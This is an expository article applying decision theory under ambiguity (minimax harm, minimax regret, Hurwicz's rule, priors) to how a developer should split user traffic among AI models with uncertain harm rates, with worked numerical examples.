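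Sometimes a developer has to use a single model, for instance because it can't afford to maintain two. Minimax regret then picks A, whose largest regret is 5, compared with 10 for B. Manski gives the general comparison. In terms of harm, A's largest regret is its highest rate minus B's lowest, and B's is its highest rate minus A's lowest. Rearranging the comparison shows that minimax regret picks the model whose bounds have the lower midpoint. A uniform prior and Hurwicz's rule with equal weights therefore make the same choice between two models when traffic can't be split.

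### The case for and against each rule

Minimax harm puts all traffic on A, which guarantees that harm won't exceed 6 per 10,000 if the bounds are right. The minimax-regret split could cause 8. If a contract or a regulator set a limit of 7, a developer would have a good reason to prefer minimax harm. *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides from TU Delft in the Netherlands, recommends the rule for people in charge of health, security or safety.

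The usual objection to minimax harm is that it is too pessimistic. Dominitz and Manski recount that the statistician Leonard Savage raised this objection in a 1951 review of Wald's book and proposed what became minimax regret instead. Suppose A's harm rate were between 5.9 and 6 per 10,000 and B's between 0 and 6.1. Minimax harm would send all the traffic to A, so the developer would give up the chance to prevent up to 6 harms per 10,000 to avoid a risk of at most 0.2 extra. Minimax regret would send about 97 percent of the traffic to B.

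Harm that the developer can't prevent can also change the minimax-harm recommendation. With the original bounds, suppose that whenever A is at 6 and B at 1, fraudsters posing as the service cause another 20 harms per 10,000, whichever model answers. The worst case is now 26 for A and 21 for B, so minimax harm switches all traffic from A to B. The minimax-regret split doesn't change, because regret depends only on the difference between the models, which is the same as before in every case.

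The optimistic rule is hard to justify in a safety decision. It suits people who stand to gain a lot and lose little. It also favors models the developer knows less about, because their intervals are wider and usually have lower minimums. Minimax harm is biased against such models. B's upper bound is 12 only because the detector may miss three-quarters of B's harms, so a better-calibrated detector might make B the choice without any change in the model.

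Hurwicz's rule lets the developer be cautious without looking only at the worst case, but it is unclear how to choose λ. Given the same evidence, a developer with a λ of 0.1 would send all traffic to B, and one with a λ of 0.2 would send it all to A. The rule also ignores everything between the extremes. If the developer had reason to think that B's rate was almost certainly below 3, but could not rule out 12, B's score would stay the same.

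A prior can take such information into account, and this is the main argument for expected harm. But the same ignorance can lead to different priors, depending on the unit the developer uses. The developer could count conversations per harm instead of harms per 10,000 conversations, which gives a range of 1,667 to 5,000 for A and 833 to 10,000 for B. If every value in these ranges is equally likely, the expected harm rates are 3.3 per 10,000 conversations for A and 2.7 for B, so all traffic goes to B.

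People who start from different priors usually come to agree once they have enough data, but more records of the same kind won't resolve a disagreement about where a harm rate lies within its bounds. Dominitz and Manski therefore object to placing a prior on missing data, since researchers commonly have little credible basis for choosing one.

Minimax regret requires neither a prior nor a weight. Dominitz and Manski find it appealing because the largest regret measures how far an allocation could be from the best one. Its main weakness is that regret depends on which options are available. If the developer adds a third model, the lowest achievable harm may change in some cases, which changes the regret of every allocation in those cases. The relative shares of A and B can then change without any new information about either. Minimax regret also depends only on extreme cases, so like minimax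 harm, it is sensitive to an upper bound that rests on a doubtful assumption.

### What each rule must give up

One can also judge decision rules by listing conditions that any sensible rule should satisfy and checking which rules satisfy them. The mathematician John Milnor did this in *Games Against Nature* (1951), a research memorandum published in a book in 1954. Every rule he examined violates at least one attractive condition.

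| Condition | Rules that violate it |
|---|---|
| Adding an option does not change how the existing options compare | Minimax regret |
| Describing one possibility as two identical ones changes nothing | Expected harm with equal probabilities |
| Adding the same harm to every option in one possibility changes nothing | Minimax harm, optimistic rule, Hurwicz's rule |
| An option that is never worse and sometimes better ranks strictly higher | Minimax harm, optimistic rule, Hurwicz's rule, minimax regret |

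The second row concerns developers who give every possibility the same probability. Suppose again that either A is at 6 and B at 1, or A is at 2 and B at 12. With equal probabilities, expected harm is 4 for A and 6.5 for B, so the developer chooses A. The developer then notices that the first combination could arise through medical, legal or coding advice, and lists it as three possibilities. Each of the four possibilities now has a probability of one-quarter, so expected harm is 5 for A and 3.75 for B, and the choice switches to B. A developer with a genuine prior would divide the first combination's original probability among the three, which would leave the expected harms and the choice unchanged.

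The last row may seem easy to repair. Suppose a patched version of A is sometimes safer than A and never more harmful, but still causes 6 harms per 10,000 in the worst case. Minimax harm ranks the two equally, though the developer could simply drop the old version before applying the rule. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, shows that the conflict goes deeper. His proof needs only three options, which in terms of harm look like this:

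| | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 | Possibility 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Model Y | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Model Z | 1 | 1 | 2 |

X causes the same number of harms in possibility 2 as in possibility 3, and so does Y. If we merge those two possibilities, X causes 1 harm in one possibility and 2 in the other, and Y does the reverse. We have no reason to think either possibility is likelier, so X and Y are equally good, and describing one possibility as two should not change that. Y and Z cause the same numbers of harms but in different possibilities, so they are also equally good. It follows that X and Z are equally good, even though Z is never worse than X and is better in possibility 2.

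To escape the contradiction, one must give up at least one of five conditions: independence from added options, indifference to how one divides up the possibilities, equal treatment of equally uncertain possibilities, strict preference for dominating options, or transitivity (if X is as good as Y and Y is as good as Z, then X is as good as Z). Some people reject equal probabilities because the probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Gustafsson concludes that no plausible rule can avoid this dependence.

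Puppe and Schlag (2007), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, show how minimax harm and minimax regret differ, starting from six conditions that both rules satisfy. Minimax harm is the only rule meeting these conditions that is also unaffected by added options and by unavoidable harm of the same amount in every possibility. Minimax regret is the only one that is unaffected by unavoidable harm even when the amount varies between possibilities, and by added options that are not the single best choice in any possibility. Under minimax regret, a new model can therefore change the comparison between A and B only if it would be safer than both in some possibility.

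Both results require some overlap between the outcomes achievable in different possibilities. Puppe and Schlag found that without this overlap, the conditions that otherwise single out minimax harm also allow ignoring the bad possibilities altogether.

The econometrician Jörg Stoye has derived minimax regret from eight axioms, which *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) summarises. These axioms too contain only weakened forms of independence from added options. In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011), Stoye treats failures of full independence as the behavioural sign of ambiguity. On that reading, if a developer's preference between A and B depends on what else is available, this is a sign that the developer has no settled probabilities for the harm rates of A and B.

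Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz started from different conditions and arrived at rules that depend only on the best and worst outcomes. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) calls this a strong argument for Hurwicz's rule. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism* is more doubtful. It shows that slightly strengthening the dominance requirement makes the conditions contradict each other, and its author, though sympathetic to Hurwicz, finds looking only at the extremes too restrictive. Each of these rules follows from some plausible list of axioms, so the axioms alone cannot settle the choice, but a developer can use them to see what it accepts by adopting a rule. For example, minimax regret's recommendation depends on which models are available, which is a bigger concern for a developer that often adds and retires models than for one with two fixed suppliers.

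### Using several priors, or degrees of possibility

A developer may know too little to choose one prior but enough to rule some out. It can then choose the allocation that minimises the largest expected regret across the remaining priors. This is the same as minimising expected harm if only one prior remains, and the same as minimax regret if none are ruled out.

In the same two-combination example, let *p* be the probability that A is at 6 and B at 1. Expected harm is 2 + 4*p* for A and 12 − 11*p* for B, so B is better if *p* is above 2/3. A developer who is sure only that *p* lies between 0.3 and 0.5 should send everything to A, because A has the lower expected harm under every prior in that set. If *p* could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8, the safer model depends on the prior. The largest expected regret is then 4 with all traffic on A and 5 with all traffic on B, but only 3.3 if one-third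 goes to B. The developer should therefore send one-third to B, the same split that minimax regret gives without any prior. In this example, narrowing the set of priors changes the allocation only once the same model is safer under all the remaining priors.

Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, study this approach when the planner also has data from a limited sample. They use one prior for what the data can reveal and allow any prior for what the data cannot reveal. The planner can look for the worst prior either before seeing the data, when choosing a rule for responding to them, or afterwards, when choosing an action. These two methods normally lead to the same decision when there is a single prior, but generally not when there is a set of priors, and Aradillas Fernández and colleagues do not recommend one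 over the other. They found that when the data leave it unclear which treatment is better, the best choice after seeing the data is always a split.

*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) covers the case where the developer may be unsure what belongs inside the bounds. In the usual theory, a harm rate of 12 for B is either possible or impossible. Dominitz and Manski give each pair of harm rates a degree of membership between 0 and 1, and multiply its regret by that number. Unlike probabilities, the degrees need not add up to one, so the developer can lower one without raising another. If A at 6 with B at 1 has a degree of 1, and A at 2 with B at 12 has a degree of 0.5, weighted minimax regret sends half the traffic to B instead of one-third.

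Dominitz and Manski propose three requirements for such a rule. It should never rank a dominated option strictly above the option that dominates it, and it should ignore possibilities with a degree of zero. If it picks an option that is best in some possibility, it should still pick an option that is best in that possibility when the possibility's degree rises. The weighted versions of expected welfare and minimax regret always meet all three requirements, but weighted maximin often does not. When every outcome has positive welfare, for example, multiplying an impossible case's welfare by zero makes it the worst case. The proposal does not include a method for setting the degrees, so it is open to the same objection as a prior or a Hurwicz weight.

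### Can any of these choices be called optimal?

According to Manski, a choice among undominated options can be reasonable but not optimal. To call it optimal, the planner would have to accept one of the theories that fit the data and reject the rest, a claim Manski considers fragile. Dominitz and Manski likewise do not rank expected welfare, maximin and minimax regret against one another. A developer could therefore defend either sending all traffic to A or sending a third of it to B.

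Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probabilities, disagree. Savage, who had proposed minimax regret in 1951, published axioms in 1954 and proved that anyone who obeys them acts as though maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, write that anyone who accepts the axioms must treat all uncertainty like ordinary probability. On this view, a developer has beliefs about B's harm rate even if it never writes them down, and its best allocation is the one with the lowest expected harm under those beliefs. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* treats minimax regret's dependence on which options are listed as one sign of what goes wrong when people depart from expected utility.

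The disagreement affects whether to split traffic. Under a single prior, sending one-third of the traffic to B minimises expected harm only if A and B have the same expected harm rate, in which case every other allocation does equally well. A developer who thinks the split is strictly better than sending all traffic to either model therefore cannot be minimising expected harm under any prior.

Manski replies that Savage's theorem interprets choices and does not prescribe them. The theorem constructs probabilities from a pattern of hypothetical choices, and these probabilities need not have any connection to reality. One developer could obey every axiom while believing B's rate is close to 1, and another while believing it is close to 12. They would send all their traffic to different models, and the axioms would not show which developer was mistaken. Dominitz and Manski add that they want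 decisions to turn out well in practice, and do not value consistency across hypothetical choices for its own sake.

If the developer has evidence for a prior, such as audits that measured the hidden harm of twenty similar models, ignoring that prior would be hard to justify. Without such evidence, the prior would be a guess, and under the expected-harm rule that guess could determine where all the traffic goes.

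## Why does minimax regret split traffic between two models, and in what proportions?

In the running example, minimax regret sends two-thirds of the traffic to A and one-third to B. These shares balance the harm the developer could have avoided if A turns out to be the worse model against the harm it could have avoided if B does.

### Deriving the shares

Let *x* be the share of traffic sent to A, so B gets 1 − *x*. Total harm per 10,000 conversations is *xa* + (1 − *x*)*b*, and regret is this total minus the harm rate of the safer model.

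If A is the worse model, the developer should have sent all traffic to B, and its regret is *x*(*a* − *b*). This is at most 5*x*, when A causes 6 harms and B causes 1. If B is the worse model, regret is (1 − *x*)(*b* − *a*), which is at most 10(1 − *x*), when B causes 12 harms and A causes 2. The developer doesn't know which model is worse, so it judges each split by the larger of the two limits.

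| Share sent to A | Largest regret if A is worse | Largest regret if B is worse | Largest regret overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 5/6 | 4.17 | 1.67 | 4.17 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Sending more traffic to A raises the limit in the second column and lowers the limit in the third. The larger limit is as small as possible when the two are equal. Solving 5*x* = 10(1 − *x*) gives *x* = 2/3, so A gets two-thirds of the traffic. An even split has a largest regret of 5, the same as sending everything to A.

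For any two models, let *l*A and *u*A be the lowest and highest harm rates of A, and *l*B and *u*B those of B. Setting *x*(*u*A − *l*B) equal to (1 − *x*)(*u*B − *l*A) gives

share of A = (*u*B − *l*A) / [(*u*B − *l*A) + (*u*A − *l*B)]

Each model's share of the traffic is proportional to its largest possible safety advantage over the other. A could be safer than B by up to 10 harms per 10,000, and B could be safer than A by up to 5, so A gets two-thirds of the traffic and B gets one-third. The formula applies only if neither model dominates the other.

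No other allocation can bring the largest regret below 3.33. The proof uses an imagined opponent who chooses the harm rates to make the developer's regret as large as possible. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (Qiu and Stoye, 2026) describes how theorists find minimax-regret rules by guessing the equilibrium of such a game and then verifying it. Here the opponent sets A's harm rate to 6 and B's to 1 with probability 2/3, and A's to 2 and B's to 12 with probability 1/3. Both models then have an expected harm rate of 4.67, as does any split between them. The safer model's harm rate averages 1.33, so every allocation has an expected regret of 3.33. An allocation's largest regret can't be smaller than its expected regret.

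### Manski's formula for treatments

Manski derived this formula for a planner choosing between two treatments, in a 2007 textbook and a 2009 lecture. He had first shown that minimax regret splits a population when the planner's uncertainty comes from missing outcomes. In 2005 he proved that, whatever the source of the uncertainty, if either treatment could be the better one and a mild continuity condition holds, there is exactly one minimax-regret allocation, and it gives both treatments a positive share. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) also credits Manski with the result for partially identified welfare. Manski (2009), in *The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture*, used it to argue more broadly for diversifying treatments when the best one is unknown.

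Manski states the formula in terms of welfare. If mean welfare lies between αL and αU under treatment A and between βL and βU under treatment B, then

share of B = (βU − αL) / [(αU − βL) + (βU − αL)]

This is the same rule. If we measure welfare as the number of conversations without harm per 10,000, A's interval of 2 to 6 harms becomes 9,994 to 9,998, and B's interval of 1 to 12 becomes 9,988 to 9,999. B's share of traffic is (9,999 − 9,994) / [(9,998 − 9,988) + (9,999 − 9,994)], or 5/15, which again leaves two-thirds for A.

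### What the split costs in the worst case

If both models are at their highest rates, the split causes 8 harms per 10,000 conversations, while A alone would cause 6. For a service with ten million conversations a month, that means up to 8,000 harms instead of 6,000.

A critic can argue that lower regret does not justify the 2,000 extra harms. Those harms would happen to real users, whereas regret compares the outcome with a choice that the developer had no way of knowing was better. The developer could have guaranteed at most 6 harms per 10,000, but gave that up to use a model it knew might be twice as harmful. Many institutions reason as the critic does. Manski observes that decision makers commonly keep an existing treatment until they have considerable evidence that a new one is better. Qiu and Stoye, who use minimax regret themselves, call its use of randomisation a "maybe controversial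 feature" and refer readers to Manski for a defence.

Manski replies that the planner can make two kinds of error: choosing A when B is better (Type A) and choosing B when A is better (Type B). Sending everything to A rules out Type B errors but leaves the developer fully exposed to Type A errors. Suppose A causes 6 harms per 10,000 and B causes 1. With all traffic on A, users would suffer 6,000 harms a month, 5,000 more than with B. Manski sees no intrinsic reason to weigh the two errors differently, so these users count as much as the 2,000 the critic has in mind. The split allows some errors of both kinds but limits the avoidable harm from either to 3.33 per 10,000.

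A developer with a reason to treat the errors differently can weight them differently. If it counts avoidable harm from using B twice as heavily, the balance becomes 5*x* = 20(1 − *x*), and A's share rises to 80 percent. With a weight of five, it rises to 91 percent. No finite weight moves all the traffic to A, so a developer that keeps everything on A must be using some other rule, such as minimax harm.

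The developer can also limit worst-case harm directly. With a share *x* of traffic on A, the worst case is 12 − 6*x* harms per 10,000. If a contract allows at most 7, the developer must send at least 5/6 of traffic to A. Sending exactly 5/6 keeps the largest regret at 4.17, compared with 5 for sending everything to A.

As B's upper bound rises, B's share of traffic shrinks, which limits the extra harm. If B could cause 102 harms per 10,000 instead of 12, it would get just under 5 percent of the traffic, and worst-case harm would be about 10.6. However high B's upper bound goes, the split adds less than 5 harms to A's worst case, and 5 is also the most extra harm that sending everything to A could cause compared with sending everything to B. A critic could still object that 10.6 is far above the worst case of 6 from using A alone.

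How much we give up by splitting traffic also depends on whether both models can be at their worst at the same time. Manski illustrates diversification with an imaginary disease called x-pox, which kills everyone who goes without effective treatment. Exactly one of two proposed treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If everyone gets the same treatment, either everyone survives or everyone dies, whereas giving each treatment to half the population guarantees that half survive. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy.

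Splitting is easier to justify for x-pox than for the running example. One of the x-pox treatments must work, so splitting reduces the largest possible number of deaths. In the running example, A and B can both be at their highest rates, and then sending traffic to B only adds harm. If one model could be at its highest rate only when the other was at its lowest, the two-thirds split would cause at most 5.33 harms per 10,000, and the critic's objection would no longer apply.

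### A new model against one with a known harm rate

Developers often compare a new model with an old one they know much better. Suppose the old model causes exactly 5 harms per 10,000 conversations, and the new model is A, whose interval is 2 to 6. A could be safer by up to 3 harms, and the old model could be safer by up to 1. Minimax regret therefore gives A 3/4 of the traffic and the old model 1/4. The largest regret is then 0.75, compared with 1 if everything goes to A and 3 if everything stays on the old model.

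The general formula becomes simpler when one harm rate is known. Manski gives the version for choosing between an existing treatment and an innovation. With a known harm rate *k* for the old model and an interval from *l* to *u* for the new one, it becomes

share of the new model = (*k* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)

The new model's share is the fraction of its interval that lies below the old model's harm rate. B's interval runs from 1 to 12, and 4/11 of it lies below the old model's rate of 5, so B would get about 36 percent of the traffic if it were the new model. The fraction equals the probability that the new model is safer if every rate in its interval is equally likely. However, a developer who believed in those equal probabilities and minimised expected harm would send all traffic to the new model if it were A, whose mean rate of 4 is below 5, and none if it were B, whose mean rate is 6.5.

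Minimax harm keeps all traffic on the old model whether A or B is the alternative, because either could cause more than the old model's known 5 harms per 10,000. Manski calls the equivalent rule for welfare "ultra-conservative", since the planner rejects an innovation if there is any possibility that it is worse. In return, the developer gets a lower worst case than by sending 3/4 of the traffic to A, which could cause 5.75 harms per 10,000.

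Minimax regret gives even a completely untested model some traffic. In one of Manski's examples, a school district knows that its students complete 2.7 years of high school on average within four years. It is considering an extra summer programme, and knows only that the average with the programme would be between 0 and 4 years. Minimax regret assigns 32.5 percent of the students to the programme. A model with no safety data could cause anywhere from 0 to 10,000 harms per 10,000 conversations. If the old model causes 5, the untested model would get 5/10,000 of the traffic, or one conversation in every 2,000. This share is much smaller because the old model's harm rate is already close to zero, so the untested model could be only slightly safer but far more harmful.

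### Why only the difference between the models matters

The harm rates affect regret only through *b* − *a*, the number of extra harms B causes. The developer therefore needs only the largest and smallest possible values of this difference. Manski writes M(A) for A's largest possible advantage over B and M(B) for B's largest possible advantage over A. In this notation, the rule is

share of A = M(A) / [M(A) + M(B)]

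This version does not require independent bounds. In the running example, M(A) is 10 and M(B) is 5, the same numbers as in the earlier formula. The two versions give the same numbers whenever A's harm rate can be at its lowest while B's is at its highest, and the reverse is also possible. If either combination is impossible, at least one of the advantages in the earlier formula is too large.

Qiu and Stoye start from the difference in welfare between the two policies. They set the existing policy's welfare to zero and assume that the effect of switching lies within *k* of a value μ that can be estimated from the data. When sampling error is negligible and the sign of the effect is uncertain, their rule gives the new policy a share of (μ + *k*)/(2*k*). Compared with B, A prevents between −5 and 10 harms per 10,000, so μ is 2.5 and *k* is 7.5, which makes A's share 10/15 again.

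A developer can therefore change the split by comparing the models directly, even if it learns nothing new about either one alone. Suppose it sends the same requests to both models, and reviewers establish that B causes at most 6 more harms per 10,000 than A. Each model's own interval stays the same, since B can still cause 12 harms if A causes 6. But A's largest possible advantage falls from 10 to 6, so its share of traffic falls from 67 to 55 percent, and the largest regret falls from 3.33 to 2.73.

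### One detector for both models

The bounds on two models are often linked because the developer uses the same detector for both. Suppose a detector raises no false alarms and flags 4 of every 10,000 conversations with A and 3 with B. It catches an unknown share of harms, between 1/4 and all of them, and this share is the same for both models. By the formula in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, each harm rate lies between the flag rate and the flag rate divided by the lowest sensitivity. A's interval therefore runs from 4 to 16 and B's from 3 to 12. (These intervals belong to this example only.)

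| Detector's sensitivity | Harm rate of A | Harm rate of B | Extra harm from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 12 | 4 |

B is safer at every possible sensitivity, even though the intervals overlap over most of their length. A's largest possible advantage is zero, so B should get all the traffic.

A developer that treated the bounds as independent would conclude that A could be safer by up to 12 − 4 = 8 harms and B by up to 16 − 3 = 13. The formula for independent bounds would then give A a share of 8/21, or 38 percent. That split would cause between 0.4 and 1.5 more harms per 10,000 than sending all traffic to B. The mistake is pairing B's highest rate with A's lowest, which would require the same detector to miss both three-quarters of all harms and none of them.

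The same detector may be more sensitive to one model's harms than to the other's. The next table shows how the split changes as we let the two sensitivities differ by a larger factor, in either direction, while both stay between 1/4 and 1.

| Largest factor between the sensitivities | A's largest advantage | B's largest advantage | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always equal) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 8 | 14% |
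| 2 | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| 4 (independent) | 8 | 13 | 38% |

A is safer only if the detector is more than a third better at catching A's harms than B's. A developer that can rule this out should send everything to B, even if it doesn't know whether the detector catches most harms or only a quarter of them. But if the developer wrongly assumes equal sensitivities when they could differ by a factor of 4, sending everything to B could cause 8 more harms per 10,000 than sending everything to A. The largest regret under the 38 percent split would be about 5 per 10,000.

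A link can also change the traffic shares without making either model dominated. In the running example, A's harm rate can be as low as 2 only if two of its four flags are false alarms. If the detector's false-alarm rate is the same for both models, B would also have two false alarms, leaving only one of its three flags real. Even with a sensitivity of 1/4, B would then cause at most 4 harms, so A's harm rate cannot be 2 while B's is 12.

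If the two models have equal false-alarm rates, each model's largest possible advantage occurs when there are no false alarms. A's is 8, when A causes 4 harms and B causes 12, and B's is 3, when A causes 6 harms and B causes 3. Each model's interval is unchanged, but A's share of traffic rises from 67 to 73 percent and the largest regret falls from 3.33 to 2.18.

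## What changes with three or more models?

When either of two models could be the safer one, minimax regret always splits the traffic. With three or more undominated models, it may send all the traffic to one. Stoye (2006) found this in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments*, which solves the problem for any finite number of treatments.

With two models, only one share can be adjusted, and the two largest regrets are equal at exactly one split. With three models, moving traffic from A to B also increases the regret if the third model turns out to be the safest.

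Manski had already noticed in 2005 that giving everyone a single treatment could be a minimax-regret choice among three, but only in a special case. In the running example, the third supplier would have to secretly forward two-thirds of its requests to A and one-third to B, so that sending everything to it would amount to splitting the traffic. Stoye's result does not require such a supplier.

### Adding model C to the example

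Suppose another supplier offers model C, whose harm rate lies between 1 and 12 per 10,000, the same interval as B's. The bounds on all three models are independent. For several allocations, the table shows the largest regret in each case: A is safest, B is safest, or C is safest.

| Shares of A, B and C | If A is safest | If B is safest | If C is safest | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
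| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 5.05 | 5.05 | 5.05 |
| 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3.33 | 5.17 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 7 | 7 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 6.67 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 6.67 |

The old split, two-thirds to A and one-third to B, now has a largest regret of 7, because A could be at 6 and B at 12 while C, which gets no traffic, is at 1. Sending everything to A has a largest regret of 5, and no other allocation does as well. Let *p* be B's share and *q* be C's. If A is at 6, B at 1 and C at 12, regret is 5 − 5*p* + 6*q*. If A is at 6, B at 12 and C at 1, it is 5 − 5*q* + 6*p*. The average of the two is 5 + (*p* + *q*)/2, so if B or C gets any traffic, at least one of them exceeds 5.

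With only A and B, if A causes 6 harms per 10,000 conversations and B causes 1, moving traffic to B prevents an average of 5 harms per 10,000 conversations moved. When C is added, the developer doesn't know whether B or C has the lower harm rate. If it divides the moved traffic equally between them, half of that traffic prevents 5 harms per 10,000 conversations and the other half adds 6.

### The general solution

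Let model *i* have a share *x*ᵢ of the traffic and a harm rate between *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ. If every model were at its highest rate, total harm would be *S*, the sum of all the *x*ᵢ*u*ᵢ. Regret measured against model *i* is largest when that model is at its lowest rate and all the others are at their highest. Total harm is then *S* − *x*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − *l*ᵢ), and subtracting model *i*'s own rate gives a regret of

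*S* − *l*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − *l*ᵢ)

The allocation's largest regret, *R*, is the highest of these numbers across the models. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Mastin, Jaillet and Chin, 2014) derives a more general formula for choosing sets of items with uncertain costs. This is the special case where each set contains one item. Finding the shares that minimise *R* is a linear programme, meaning that the quantity to minimise and the constraints are linear in the unknowns. Standard software solves such problems immediately, even with hundreds of models.

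With independent bounds, the developer can also find the answer by hand. Define a cut-off *t* = *S* − *R*. For no regret to exceed *R*, each model's share must be at least

max(0, *t* − *l*ᵢ)/(*u*ᵢ − *l*ᵢ)

Each model gets a share of traffic equal to the fraction of its interval that lies below the cut-off *t*. When the old model's harm rate was known, the new model's share was the same fraction, with the known rate as the cut-off. Any traffic left over goes to the model with the lowest upper bound, because that adds least to *S*.

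It remains to find the cut-off. Let *m* be the lowest upper bound of any model on the list. Raising *t* lowers *R* = *S* − *t* directly, but it also moves traffic from the model with that bound to models with higher ones, which raises *S*. For each unit by which *t* rises, *S* goes up by the sum of

(*u*ᵢ − *m*)/(*u*ᵢ − *l*ᵢ)

over all models whose lower bound is below the cut-off. The developer should therefore start at the lowest *l*ᵢ and raise *t* until this sum reaches 1 or there is no traffic left over.

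With only A and B, *m* is 6. A contributes nothing to the sum and B contributes 6/11, so the sum never reaches 1. The cut-off rises until the traffic runs out, at *t* = 4.67, where A has two-thirds and B one-third. For any two models, the sum has at most one positive term, which is below 1 unless one model dominates the other, so two undominated models always share the traffic. Adding C makes the sum 12/11 from the start, because B and C contribute 6/11 each. The cut-off therefore stays at 1, and A gets all the traffic.

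The next table gives the solution for A, B and one additional model with various intervals.

| Interval of the added model | Share of A | Share of B | Share of the added model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added model | 67% | 33% | – | 3.33 |
| 7 to 20 | 67% | 33% | 0 | 3.33 |
| 5 to 8 | 67% | 33% | 0 | 3.33 |
| 3 to 9 | 82% | 18% | 0 | 4.09 |
| 1 to 12 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 to 6 | 38% | 23% | 38% | 3.85 |

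The model with a harm rate between 7 and 20 has no effect because A dominates it. The model between 5 and 8 could be the safest of the three, but its lower bound is above the cut-off of 4.67, so it gets no traffic and doesn't change the split between A and B. The model between 3 and 9 also gets no traffic, but adding it moves almost half of B's share to A.

When the bounds are independent and minimax regret assigns all traffic to one of several undominated models, that model is the one with the lowest upper bound, which minimax harm would also use. In the running example, adding C therefore removes the difference between the two rules, and the largest possible harm falls from 8 to 6 per 10,000.

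A small change in a bound can also shift the shares sharply. Suppose B and C both have an upper bound of 10.9 instead of 12. A then gets 44 percent of the traffic, and B and C get 28 percent each. If their upper bound is 11.1, A gets everything. The largest regret is about 5 in both cases, so a developer near the threshold between them can choose either allocation with little effect on its largest regret. It could then choose by worst-case harm, which favours A.

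### When B and C are the same model

A supplier may sell one model under two names, or two suppliers may resell the same one. If B and C are identical, they have the same harm rate, so one can't be at 1 while the other is at 12. The developer is back to choosing between two models. It should send two-thirds of the traffic to A and one-third to the other model, under either name or both, which makes the largest regret 3.33 again. A developer that didn't notice that B and C were the same would send everything to A, and its largest regret would be 5.

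Two versions of one model are a more common case. If B and C were trained on mostly the same data, their harm rates might never differ by more than 5 per 10,000, though each could be anywhere from 1 to 12. If B's rate is 1, C's is at most 6, so traffic sent to C by mistake does no more harm than it would have done on A. The best allocation is 60 percent to A and 20 percent each to B and C, with a largest regret of 4. Splitting remains worthwhile as long as the rates of B and C always differ by less than 10.

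For links of this kind, the developer can list the possible combinations of harm rates and solve the linear programme with one constraint for each. Mastin and colleagues cover this version too. A result in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* implies that, however long the list is, at most three combinations determine the split among three models if the best split is unique. The developer should check the evidence for those combinations first.

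### Many models with the same interval

If *n* models all have the same interval, their upper bounds are equal, so the sum that stops the cut-off is zero. The traffic therefore runs out first, and each model gets an equal share. The largest regret is (*n* − 1)/*n* times the interval's width. For copies of B's interval, which is 11 wide, that is 5.5 with two models, 7.33 with three and 9.9 with ten. Sending all the traffic to one model would give 11, so splitting it cuts the largest regret by half with two models but by only a tenth with ten.

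Mastin and colleagues prove that splitting traffic can at most halve the largest regret when the models' bounds are independent. They also show that the single model with the lowest midpoint never has more than twice the largest regret of the best split, so a developer that can run only one model knows how much it could be giving up. When the bounds are linked, splitting can reduce the largest regret by more than half. If exactly one of ten models has a flaw that causes 10 harms per 10,000, and the others cause none, choosing any one model gives a largest regret of 10, while an even split gives a regret of 1.

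Largest regret also rises with *n*, even though no model is more harmful than before. With ten candidates whose harm rates each lie between 1 and 12 per 10,000, total harm cannot exceed 12 per 10,000, the same as with one. The developer could cut its largest regret from 9.9 to zero by removing nine of the ten from the list, because a single candidate has no alternative to compare it with. Regret figures based on different lists are therefore not comparable, and a low figure can't be taken as evidence of safety without checking which models were on the list.

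### Is it irrational to drop B because of C?

When C arrives, the developer stops using B, even though it has learned nothing new about A or B and doesn't use C. If C's supplier withdraws the offer the next day, B gets a third of the traffic again. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret on these grounds in 1954, according to lecture slides from CeMMAP, a research centre in London. Minimax regret here violates a condition that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under minimax harm or expected harm, C can take traffic from B only if C receives that traffic.

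With three or more models, the developer can't keep a fixed ranking of them. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player who minimises regret is indifferent between three actions. When one becomes unavailable, the player strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other, so no single ranking can produce both choices.

Comparing models two at a time can even lead in a circle, as *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* shows. Suppose the developer must use a single model, and the harm rates per 10,000 are one of these three combinations:

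| | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 | Possibility 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Model Y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Model Z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

When only X and Y are compared, X has a largest regret of 2 and Y has a largest regret of 1, so Y is preferred. In the same way, Z beats Y, and X beats Z. A developer that tested each challenger against its current model would replace X with Y, Y with Z and Z with X, all without new evidence. Such cycles can't occur when the bounds are independent, because the comparison between two models then depends only on their midpoints.

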